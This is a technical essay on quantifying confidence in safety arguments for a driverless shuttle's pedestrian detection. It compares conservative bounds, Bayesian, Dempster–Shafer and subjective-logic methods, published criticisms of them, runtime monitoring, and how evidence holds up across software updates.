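Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that some doubt about a safety claim is inevitable. Their conservative bound gives the most that this doubt can add to the risk. If x is the doubt that the failure probability is below y, then

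**expected failure probability ≤ x + (1 − x)y**

The bound assumes the worst case consistent with the claim. With probability 1 − x, the claim is true and the failure probability is at most y. With probability x, the claim is false and the system could fail every time. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 × 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 0.05, or one missed pedestrian in 20. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt, so a stricter limit with the same confidence would hardly change the bound.

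A 5% chance that the shuttle detects no pedestrians at all is implausibly high. If the developer can show that the shuttle would miss at most a share z of pedestrians even if the claim is false, the bound becomes xz + (1 − x)y, where x is the probability that the claim is false and y is the largest share the shuttle would miss if the claim is true.

| Confidence in the limit | Limit (y) | Worst case if the claim is false (z) | Expected miss probability, at most |
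|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 85.5% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.9995% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

With a worst case of 0.001, the bound is nearly a thousand times lower but still six times the shuttle's limit. The 85.5% row applies if the developer has only 90% confidence in the assumptions behind the test, since 0.95 × 0.9 is 0.855. To meet the limit with the same worst case, the developer could aim for 99.5% confidence in a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶. That would take about 1.06 million encounters without a miss, or 21 years for a fleet of 50.

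The figure of 0.001 also needs evidence. A clean run of 300,000 encounters would practically rule out a miss probability that high, but only if the log is accurate and the encounters are representative, and the developer may be wrong about those assumptions. A separate argument would be better, for example that the new sensors can't do much worse than the original camera, which missed a fraction 0.00118 of pedestrians.

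Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula of the same form. It multiplies the risk if the safety argument is correct by the probability that it is correct, then adds the risk without the argument multiplied by the probability that the argument is incorrect. The developer then has two quantities that are hard to estimate instead of one, but both matter to the decision.

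Safety arguments for highly critical systems have turned out to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a careful assessment can fail. Strigini (2025), in his slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and adds that he isn't talking about human wickedness.

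### A small argument worked three ways

To use the conservative bound, the developer needs a value for x, and several methods are meant to calculate one from the structure of the argument. A small argument is enough to compare them. Its top claim is that the shuttle meets the limit for missed detection. This depends on two subclaims, that the log is accurate and that the encounters are representative. An audit supports the first, and a comparison with weather records and a review by outside experts support the second.

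All the results are invented. The audit passed all 18 checks, the weather comparison agreed on all eight points, and the experts gave six favourable answers and two unfavourable ones.

A Bayesian network gives each claim one probability. By the counting formula that CUBICS uses for detection rates, the log is accurate with probability 19/20, or 0.95. The 14 favourable and two unfavourable results on representativeness give 15/18, or 0.83. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, describe a version by Hobbs and Lloyd that combines the subclaims with a "noisy-AND":

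**P(top claim) = (1 − leakage) × Π (1 − weight × P(subclaim is false))**

Leakage is the chance that the top claim is false even if every subclaim is true. Here it can represent the 5% doubt that remains after the statistical test. Each weight measures how much a false subclaim damages the top claim. If a false subclaim always defeats the top claim, both weights are 1 and the result is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.83, or 0.75. If an unrepresentative test still had a one in five chance of giving the right answer, the weight for the subclaim that the test is representative would be 0.8 and the result would be 0.78.

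This formula treats the subclaims as independent, but a network can also have arrows between them. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, a wrong specification makes it likely that the software is wrong and that the test oracle, which decides if a test result is correct, is wrong too. They report that incorrect software would pass its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if developers test only when the specification is easy to test. But the printed probabilities give about 14% and 8%. The published figures follow only if a bad oracle passes incorrect software about 86% of the time instead of the printed 30%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they chose the inputs arbitrarily, and that the relationships matter more than the values.

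Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst leave some of the probability undecided. Suppose the weather comparison puts 0.8 on "representative" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the expert review puts 0.6 on "representative" and 0.2 on "not representative", and leaves 0.2 undecided. Dempster's rule multiplies each value from the comparison by each value from the review. The products that support the claim add up to 0.76, the one against it is 0.04, and the undecided one is 0.04. The remaining 0.16 comes from the pair in which the comparison supports the claim and the review opposes it. The rule discards this conflict and scales the rest up to total 1, which gives 0.90 for the claim, 0.05 against it and 0.05 undecided.

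Subjective logic, the calculus behind CUBICS, treats the same disagreement differently. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to one, along with a base rate (the prior guess in CUBICS). The formula for uncertainty is the same as in CUBICS. With r results in favour and s against, the other two are

**belief = r / (r + s + 2)**

**disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)**

The comparison therefore gives (0.8, 0, 0.2) and the review (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the same values as before. Cumulative fusion, the operator for independent evidence about one claim, adds the counts. The totals, fourteen results in favour and two against, give (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). The disbelief is more than twice what Dempster's rule produced from the same inputs, because fusion keeps the experts' objections.

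Conjunction then combines the two subclaims. With base rates of 0.5, the formulas are

**belief = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3**

**disbelief = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂**

and the rest is uncertainty. The audit's opinion is (0.9, 0, 0.1), so the conjunction is (0.76, 0.11, 0.13). The last operator, deduction, carries this opinion up to the top claim. It needs one opinion about the top claim if the subclaims are true and another if they are false. With (0.95, 0, 0.05) for the true case and complete disbelief for the false case, the result is (0.72, 0.11, 0.17).

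| Method | For the top claim | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, noisy-AND | 0.75 | 0.25 | not shown |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Subjective logic | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The methods give fairly similar figures for the support for the claim, but not for the evidence against it. A reviewer might ask what the experts objected to after seeing 0.11, but move on after seeing 0.05. None of these figures is a probability of missing a pedestrian. Putting the doubt of 0.25 from the network into the conservative bound, with a worst case of 0.001, gives an expected miss probability of up to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 26 times the limit.

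The inputs are also less reliable than they appear, because eighteen passed checks are not eighteen independent trials and the formula weights trivial and important checks equally.

### Opinions about inference steps and assumptions

The shuttle's argument has opinions for both the evidence and the step from the subclaims to the top claim. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend this to a whole argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Each goal, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion, and each link becomes an operator. Analysts choose fusion if several sources support the same claim, conjunction if all the subclaims have to hold, and a form of "or" if any one of them is enough.

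Every link also has a warrant, which is the pair of opinions that deduction needs. A reviewer can therefore criticise a step separately from its evidence. For example, they could accept the shuttle's log but reject the inference from 300,000 clean encounters to the limit, perhaps because the encounters came in clusters. They would then lower the 0.95 in the warrant and leave the audit unchanged.

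Herd and colleagues offer two ways to handle an assumption, such as that the software hasn't changed since the test. The developer can leave the claim conditional, so that every higher claim also reads "if the software hasn't changed", which keeps the assumption visible. The developer can also give the assumption its own opinion and calculate an unconditional result, after which nobody should apply the assumption again to higher claims. If the developer assigns 0.9 to the software being unchanged and 0.1 to it having changed, and has no belief in the test result after a change, the shuttle's opinion drops to (0.65, 0.20, 0.15).

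In the worked example, a top goal rests on three pieces of evidence, and every inference step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With no information about the evidence, the opinion on the top goal is entirely uncertain, as it should be. With complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal is 0.86, because several imperfect inference steps connect the evidence to the goal. With mixed evidence, belief in the top goal is 0.74, with a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

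The loss at each step seems reasonable in a small argument, but it compounds in a longer one. Ten successive steps, each with a belief of 0.95, would leave a belief of 0.60 in the conclusion even with perfect evidence. A developer who explains the reasoning in more detail could therefore end up with less confidence than one who goes straight from the test report to the conclusion, unless the more detailed argument assigns a higher belief to each smaller step.

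Missing evidence has the opposite problem. One goal in the example has no evidence, but this does not lower the fused result because an empty opinion has no effect on fusion. In the shuttle case, the developer could get a slightly better result by cancelling the expert review. Belief that the encounters are representative would rise from 0.78 to 0.80, and disbelief would fall to zero.

Herd and colleagues concede that their operators for fusion and logical combination assume independent evidence, and that real arguments often violate this assumption, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset. If the experts in the shuttle example based their answers on the weather comparison, adding the counts would use some of the evidence twice. Averaging fusion, which is meant for dependent sources, gives (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), with nearly double the uncertainty. The analyst has to know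 about the shared source to choose the right operator.

### Counterexamples

The best-known criticism of these methods comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017). *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined twelve techniques. For nine of them, the researchers got an implausible result by slightly changing the technique's own example. Two of the others had no example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for modification.

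In one case they extended a Dempster–Shafer argument to 21 hazards, 20 of which had formal verification results. When they changed the evidence for one of these from mostly favourable to 90% unfavourable, the support for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. They then merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the support dropped to 0.08.

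Multiplication would have caught the bad hazard, whereas an average hides a weak claim among many strong ones. But multiplication also penalises the developer for listing many hazards. With 95% confidence in the handling of each of 21 hazards, the product is only 34%, so an ordinary safety case would look hopeless.

Another technique gave 90.0% confidence in safety, given 99.9% confidence that the hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. This matters especially for the shuttle, where unlisted conditions could account for more risk than all the listed ones.

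In another test, a Bayesian network that treated the frequency and severity of failures separately couldn't distinguish a system whose worst failures were rare from one whose worst failures were common, even though the second system's risk was about a million times higher. This happened because the network didn't retain which frequency went with which severity. The basic risk sum avoids this problem by multiplying frequency by severity within each situation.

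Most of the techniques rely on expert judgement for their weights, but Graydon and Holloway found no substantial evidence that the resulting figures are trustworthy. An experiment tested one technique with 31 master's students. The students' judgements differed from the technique's results by about one category on a five-point scale, and from their own earlier answers by nearly as much. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation of it.

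Graydon and Holloway conclude that, without much better evidence for the techniques, nobody should use them to decide whether to release a critical system. They accept that the techniques may have value and don't claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems whose arguments score low have more accidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but it needs a large record of safety cases and accidents, and most safety arguments are confidential.

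### The hours it takes

Graydon and Holloway also doubted that analysts could apply some of the techniques to a full-size argument. One technique needs at least 51 extra elements for every piece of evidence. Diemert and Weber have estimated how much work three methods take: the Bayesian network with noisy gates, a Dempster–Shafer method and their own method, Certus.

Certus replaces probabilities with nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", represented as fuzzy sets. The analyst writes a rule for each step, such as taking the lowest level among the subclaims. If belief is "very high" that the shuttle's log is accurate but "low" that the encounters are representative, that rule gives "low" for the top claim. This is easier to explain than a fused opinion, but the analyst still has to choose the rule.

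Diemert and Weber modelled an argument as a regular tree, with its size taken from six published cases, and counted the decisions that an analyst would have to make. They assumed five minutes for each decision about evidence and half a minute for each decision about how to combine claims. They also assumed that default settings would cover 80% of the steps. For an argument of about 350 nodes, the model gives these results:

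| Method | Decisions | Modelled effort |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 hours |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 hours |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 hours |

Diemert and Weber calculated these hours without timing an analyst. They say that they chose the minutes by intuition and that the results are rough illustrations. In the first two rows, judging the evidence takes 11 hours and the method itself takes only two or three. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longer mainly because the analyst has to give two answers for each piece of evidence, at five minutes per answer. If the two answers took five minutes together, the total would be about 15 hours and the difference between the methods would almost disappear.

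Without defaults, Certus would take by far the most work, because an analyst might have to write out a result for every combination of levels. The paper reports 270 hours for this worst case, but its formula gives about 94. One of the two researchers also works for a company that sells tools for managing assurance cases. An independent trial with real analysts would be more informative than refining the model.

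Even 26 hours is little compared with six years of road testing. For a driverless vehicle, whether the result is meaningful is a more serious question than how much effort it takes, although practitioners do name effort as an obstacle, and it is a real one.

### Logic first, numbers last

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 introduces numbers at the end of the process. Reviewers first check that each claim follows from its subclaims and that the evidence supports the conclusions drawn from it. They also look for defeaters. For the shuttle, one defeater might be that the annotators and the detector both overlook people carrying large objects. The developer must either answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt and justify treating its risk as negligible.

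Residual doubts that are small individually can still matter in large numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten unresolved warnings from a software checker might be acceptable, but not a hundred. If one doubt alone poses too much risk, the developer can't call it residual and has to fix the problem.

Only then do the assessors calculate confidence, and the formula depends on how the subclaims work together. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to the same three confidence levels, 90%, 85% and 80%:

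| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Equal, separate parts of the problem | Average | 85% |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest value | 90% |
| Independent evidence for the whole claim | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

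The choice of formula changes the result from 55% to 99.7%, far more than most disagreements about the inputs would. That choice is a judgement about the argument, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't check it.

Combining confidence figures can give odd results even with the right formula. Bloomfield and Rushby consider software with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the two are diverse and independent, which gives about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, because the multiplication treats the tests as worthless if they overlap with the analysis. By their own formula for complete overlap, the confidence should be at least 95%.

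Their main answer to Graydon and Holloway is that the logical review comes before the calculation. An argument with strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard would fail that review, so nobody would calculate its average. They concede that the results of most methods, including their own, change little in response to one bad subclaim among many. With 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 5%, the average is 90.5%. They have also stopped generally using products and sums of doubts, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low.

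A better way to handle a hazard list that may be incomplete is to treat its completeness as a side claim and multiply by the confidence in that claim. If confidence in the handling of the listed hazards is 90%, then 85% confidence that the list is complete gives 76.5% confidence overall, and 0.01% confidence that it is complete gives 0.009%.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about splitting claims. The average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but if someone divides the stronger claim into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, since each part would normally have less evidence behind it. Weighting each part by its share of the risk is a better defence. The ten parts would then share the half of the weight that the undivided claim had, and the average would stay at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby use this formula themselves for separate parts of a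 problem, but it requires risk weights that Graydon and Holloway say nobody can supply reliably.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the wider dispute with two disasters. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number might have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about how the seals would behave in the cold. As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth collecting, but leave acceptance mainly to the review. That seems a sensible role for a calculated confidence, but such a figure shouldn't be used directly in the conservative bound as if it were a measurement.

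### Arguments that change after release

Burton and Herd doubt that a safety case can be purely numerical, and they don't expect any calculation to remove all the uncertainty before release. They would combine qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence and keep revising both once the system is in use. The developer might start the shuttle at walking pace with an attendant on board, check the argument's assumptions against what happens, and extend the service only if they hold.

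This approach allows for the first version of the argument being wrong, which fits the record of such arguments, but it may expose the public to the error. A fleet of 50 shuttles encounters a pedestrian in its path about 50,000 times a year. If the miss probability were 6 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the permitted 1 × 10⁻⁵, the fleet would miss about three people a year instead of one every two years. The developer would probably notice within a year or two, but some of those people might be hurt first. Iteration is much easier to defend if the early stages have other protection, such as the attendant, and the developer specifies in the argument, in advance, which observations would stop the service.

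Part of any number given for the safety of the system rests on judgement and may change. Measured rates are still needed when the argument relies mainly on judgement, because they show whether it is failing. Subjective logic could update the opinions in the argument as evidence arrives, but the updated opinions would still reflect any mistake in the argument's structure.

### What companies publish

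Companies that build driverless vehicles have published frameworks for their safety cases, but rarely a complete case with its evidence. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) divides the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe for public roads into five parts: the vehicles should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The public version states these claims in words and omits the supporting test results.

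Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) sets the absence of unreasonable risk as the goal. It considers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and includes a check on the credibility of the case. It describes how Waymo reaches a decision but doesn't derive an overall failure probability.

| Company | Published numbers | What rests on review or assumption |
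|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Crash rates compared with human drivers | Whether the remaining risk of a release is reasonable; whether the case is credible |
| Mobileye | A target of one accident caused by the car's errors per billion hours | That its subsystems fail nearly independently |
| Aurora | None in the public framework | All five main claims |

Complete arguments are easier to find for other kinds of system. The six cases that Diemert and Weber used include one for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider and a demonstration case for a medical ventilator. The six cases average 144 claims, 110 pieces of evidence and 99 defeaters. The ventilator case also lists 37 residual doubts, so readers can see what its developers left unresolved.

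No comparable public list exists for the driverless vehicles in the table. Most of their published numbers are either records of past crashes or targets. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence about the software that produced it, but each new release starts without a record, so someone has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies.

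## Keeping the figure valid after deployment

A bound on the shuttle's miss probability applies to one version of the software on one route, with a particular mix of weather and pedestrians. Any of these can change once the service is running.

If a new school opens beside the route and people are in the shuttle's path five times as often, the shuttle will hit five times as many people per crossing, even though it detects them as well as before. The original figure will then understate the risk. It will also understate the risk, without any change on the street, if the developer's original estimate of exposure was too low.

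Unfamiliar inputs are harder to notice. If a new kind of mobility scooter appears in 1 encounter in 10,000 and neither network recognises its rider, the miss probability rises by 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit. A software update might fix that problem but cause another, and the encounters recorded before the update would be evidence about the old version.

### Indicators with thresholds

Under UL 4600, developers should attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, that counts as evidence against the claim. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as the number of low-confidence classifications.

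Lagging indicators are slow to show a problem when accidents are rare. If a fleet of 50 shuttles hit people at three times its target rate of about one collision a year, it would still have a one in five chance of having no more than one collision in a given year.

Exposure is much quicker to check. The fleet is expected to meet about 137 people in its path every day, so a doubling would show up within a day or two. The rate of disagreements between the sensors takes an intermediate time to check. If the shuttles stay in their depot during fog, the camera is expected to miss someone about nine times a year, and the lidar should detect nearly all of those people. If there are 20 such cases in a year, the developer should suspect that the camera has got worse, because the chance of 20 or more at the expected rate is about 1 in 1,000.

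A dynamic safety case uses such measurements to revise the argument while the system is in service. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) points out that a traditional case can become obsolete during operation, and calls for new probabilistic measures to keep it current. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, link the indicators to the risk model behind the safety case. In their example of a self-taxiing aircraft, they use safety measurements to revise the risk assessment.

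### An update rule for a cone detector

Herd and Heinemann update the confidence in a claim directly. Their test case is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The counting formulas of subjective logic convert these results into a belief of 2,334/2,442 = 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the quality of the test data is uncertain.

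In operation, a monitor checks each frame and records a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames form a window, which gets its own opinion. A window without violations has a belief of 10/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12, while each violation moves 1/12 from belief to disbelief. The update has two steps:

1. Cumulative fusion adds the window's counts to those behind the claim.
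2. A "refuting challenger" then moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the window's disbelief.

The table shows how one window changes the original opinion before uncertainty is added. It assumes that the share of belief moved equals the window's disbelief.

| Violations in ten frames | Belief after counting alone | Belief after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
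| 1 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.954 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.159 |

By counting alone, it would take more than 200 additional misses to lower the belief as far as a single violation does here.

Herd and Heinemann tested the method in CARLA and report the results as plots. In one scene, the network misdetected several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped, then recovered slowly, ending lower than it began but with less uncertainty. In a stretch without violations, belief rose gradually. Some uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it provided too little evidence.

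The monitor compares the network's output with the true positions of the cones, which the simulator supplies. A real vehicle would need another source for these positions. The published logic also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so confidence in the cone detector rises on an empty road. For the shuttle, a similar rule would count as successes the 99 crossings in 100 where nobody is in the path. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the threshold.

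### An alarm or a probability

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because they regard a violation as a warning that needs a prompt response, and a window without violations as weak evidence that should build up slowly. With thousands of test results behind a claim, ordinary counting would barely lower confidence in it even when a detector had just failed for a whole second.

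However, the resulting belief no longer estimates anything. As evidence accumulates, each clean window raises belief by less, but a window with one violation always lowers it by about a twelfth. Suppose the detector runs at ten frames a second and meets its threshold in 999 out of 1,000 frames. If the violations are evenly spaced, belief falls to about 0.1 after 120,000 frames, or a little over three hours, and keeps falling. Gradually discounting old evidence would stop the decline, but belief would then settle at a level that depends on the discount rate. Either way, the developer can't use the result in a failure budget.

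A probabilistic method can also respond quickly, though. Counting is slow because it assumes a constant detection rate, but a Bayesian model can allow the rate to change. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the lens is dirty, and that a dirty lens makes the camera miss half of the cones instead of 4.3%. If misses are otherwise independent, each one multiplies the odds of a dirty lens by about 11.5, so five misses in a row raise its probability to about 95%.

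CUSUM, an older statistical method, works in a similar way. It adds up the evidence for a change, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that predicts how other road users will move. The alarm took 8.2 time steps when the method was given an exact description of the changed data and 12.4 when it was not, with about the same false-alarm rate.

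Herd and Heinemann suggest using their opinions to trigger action, for example when disbelief passes a threshold, and see their method as complementary to Denney and Pai's probabilities. Using the two methods for different purposes seems right. The shuttle's operator could use the fast value to decide when to stop the service, and keep a separate count for the figure in the safety case.

### Monitors that watch each input

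A runtime monitor can reject a single image before the vehicle acts on it, whereas indicators summarise many frames. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. A design-domain monitor checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, usually with other sensors. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of an error.

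They tried all three on a network that finds runways in 2,212 synthetic images taken during landing approaches. The network was wrong on 20% of the images, by a strict standard that also counts badly placed boxes. Their published shares of all images convert into these rates:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 23% | 20% |
| Out of distribution | 20% | 19% |
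| Out of model scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal figures in both columns, so two of the three did little better than chance. The design-domain monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the images came without weather data.

Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog at three levels. The out-of-distribution monitor, which uses simple properties such as brightness and the number of edges, rejected 40% of the images in light fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in heavy fog. It detected heavy fog well but was useless for detecting the network's errors, because it rejected images the network got right and images it got wrong at nearly the same rate. The network performed fairly well in fog, and its error rate rose only to 29% at the heaviest level.

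Monitors trained to predict missed objects do better but still raise many false alarms. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) summarise a lidar detector's internal activity over four frames to estimate whether the detector has just missed something on the road ahead. They tested this on 6,019 nuScenes frames, 15% of which contained a miss.

| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Share of other frames that it flags |
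|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 90% setting, about one alarm in five would be real. To catch 99%, the monitor would have to flag more than 90% of the good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one signal among others that takes little compute, and don't recommend it as a safety mechanism by itself.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision network and rejects the image when the two disagree. With the threshold set to reject 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. Some of this gain may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where at least one missed person is more likely.

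In rain, snow and fog the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%, so more than four fifths of the misses remained even with the monitor. For a shuttle, this is the most important result. The paper's conclusion claims 85% on new kinds of images as well, but its results average 34% across six such kinds, including cartoons and tattoos.

Detecting a single strange image also requires a different check from detecting a slow change in the whole image stream. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that monitoring must cover both, along with sensor data and delays in the software. If fog became twice as common on the route, no single image would look odd, but a weekly count of foggy images would show the change.

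### The shuttle's fog monitor

Staying in the depot during fog lowers the probability that both sensors miss a person to about 1 × 10⁻⁷, but only if the shuttle always recognises fog. If its monitor misses a share m of foggy encounters, then

**joint-miss probability ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × m × 0.01**

Fog accounts for 1% of encounters, and in fog both sensors miss 1 person in 100.

| Foggy encounters that the monitor misses | Joint-miss probability | Compared with the limit |
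|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | One hundredth |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | One ninth |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Half |
| 9.9% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Equal |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Twice |
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Ten times |

The developer therefore has to prove that the monitor misses no more than about a tenth of foggy encounters. This is far easier than proving that the sensors detect people in fog, because the test doesn't need any pedestrians. If the monitor recognises fog on all 29 of 29 independent occasions, the developer has 95% confidence that it misses less than 9.9%. If it misses one, the test needs 47 occasions.

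The 29 encounters with fog have to be on separate occasions, since a hundred crossings in one fog bank test the monitor little more than once. On a route with ten foggy mornings a year, collecting 29 would take about three years. The developer could collect them sooner by installing the same sensor in foggier places, if the fog there is similar. The figure of 1 × 10⁻⁷ for clear weather and rain would still need its own evidence.

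The type of fog the monitor misses also matters. With the earlier even split between thin and dense fog, the monitor could miss all the thin fog and still leave the shuttle within its limit, but it could miss only about 5% of the dense fog. A test mostly in thin fog would show very little about how often the monitor misses dense fog.

The rule also needs a measurable boundary. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use fog classes with boundaries at visibilities of 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 metres. Stopping the service below 244 metres would leave more time to react to thickening fog than stopping below 60, but would cancel more trips.

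Some delay is unavoidable, even with a perfect monitor. If fog lasts three hours and the shuttle needs five minutes to get off the road after the fog forms, the shuttle is driving for nearly 3% of the fog's duration. That alone uses more than a quarter of the permitted tenth.

False alarms would also be a problem. The runway monitor that recognised 95% of heavy fog also rejected 19% of the ordinary images. If a shuttle stopped at about one clear crossing in five, its operator would soon look for a way to switch the monitor off. A sensor that measures visibility directly would probably do better than a check on image statistics.

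### What survives a software update

The cautious approach is to discard the old record with each new version, but a developer who updates often can then never demonstrate the required figure from road experience. A fleet of 50 shuttles meets about 4,200 people in its path each month. With monthly updates, the developer could at best show, with 95% confidence, that a version misses fewer than about 7 people in 10,000, which is 72 times the limit.

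Replaying the log is much faster. The new software processes the recorded camera and lidar data from 300,000 old encounters, and the developer checks whether it would have detected each person in time. If it detects them all in time, the 3/n bound applies to the new version, provided the developer used none of these encounters to train it or to choose it from several candidates. Encounters that prompted the update are usually the first to go into the training data, so they can't be a fair test.

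A replay also reflects how the old software drove. Suppose the old software detected someone at 20 metres and braked. The later frames come from a slower shuttle, so the new software gets more chances to detect the person than it would have had at the original speed. The developer can correct for this by counting only detections early enough for the shuttle to brake in time from that speed. Changes to the planner are harder to test with replays, because people in the recording react to the old software's driving.

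The log must record which software produced each entry. Salako and Muhammad describe records that include the software version and the operating conditions, down to the type of junction and a narrow band of speeds. Without these labels, the developer can't separate evidence about the current version from evidence about earlier ones.

Researchers have also tried to reuse part of the old record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) uses conservative Bayesian inference to assess a new system from the failure history of an older one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) applies the approach to vehicles that change while in service. The developer states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation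 limits how much of the old evidence counts.

The doubts add up with each update. The table shows how much confidence remains if the developer starts with 95% confidence that the old version meets the limit:

| Confidence that each update makes the shuttle no worse | After 1 update | After 12 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | at least 90% | at least 35% |
| 99% | at least 94% | at least 83% |

New road experience can restore some of this confidence, but under the worst-case method only if the developer can claim some margin below the limit. A shuttle exactly at the limit and one just above it produce almost the same record, so a record without misses can't be used to distinguish them. If the developer has 90% confidence that the miss probability is at most 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit, the 83,000 miss-free encounters calculated earlier would be enough to reach 95% confidence that the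 shuttle meets the limit.

The claim that an update is "no worse" can be false even when every component test improves. Suppose the old camera software misses 1,180 people in a million, and the lidar also misses 100 of them. The new version misses only 600, but the lidar also misses 150 of those. The shuttle now fails to detect 50% more people, although the camera misses about half as many. The developer therefore has to compare the whole vehicle before and after the update.

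An update can also invalidate a monitor. The monitors by Yatbaz and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues learn from the internal activity of one detector, so retraining that detector means retraining and retesting the monitor. The shuttle's visibility sensor avoids this problem because it measures the air and doesn't depend on the network.

Operators can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes this as a common practice for autonomous vehicles and proposes a way to calculate the stages. Safe operation on a small scale supports confidence in a limited amount of further operation, and if that is also safe, it supports confidence in more.

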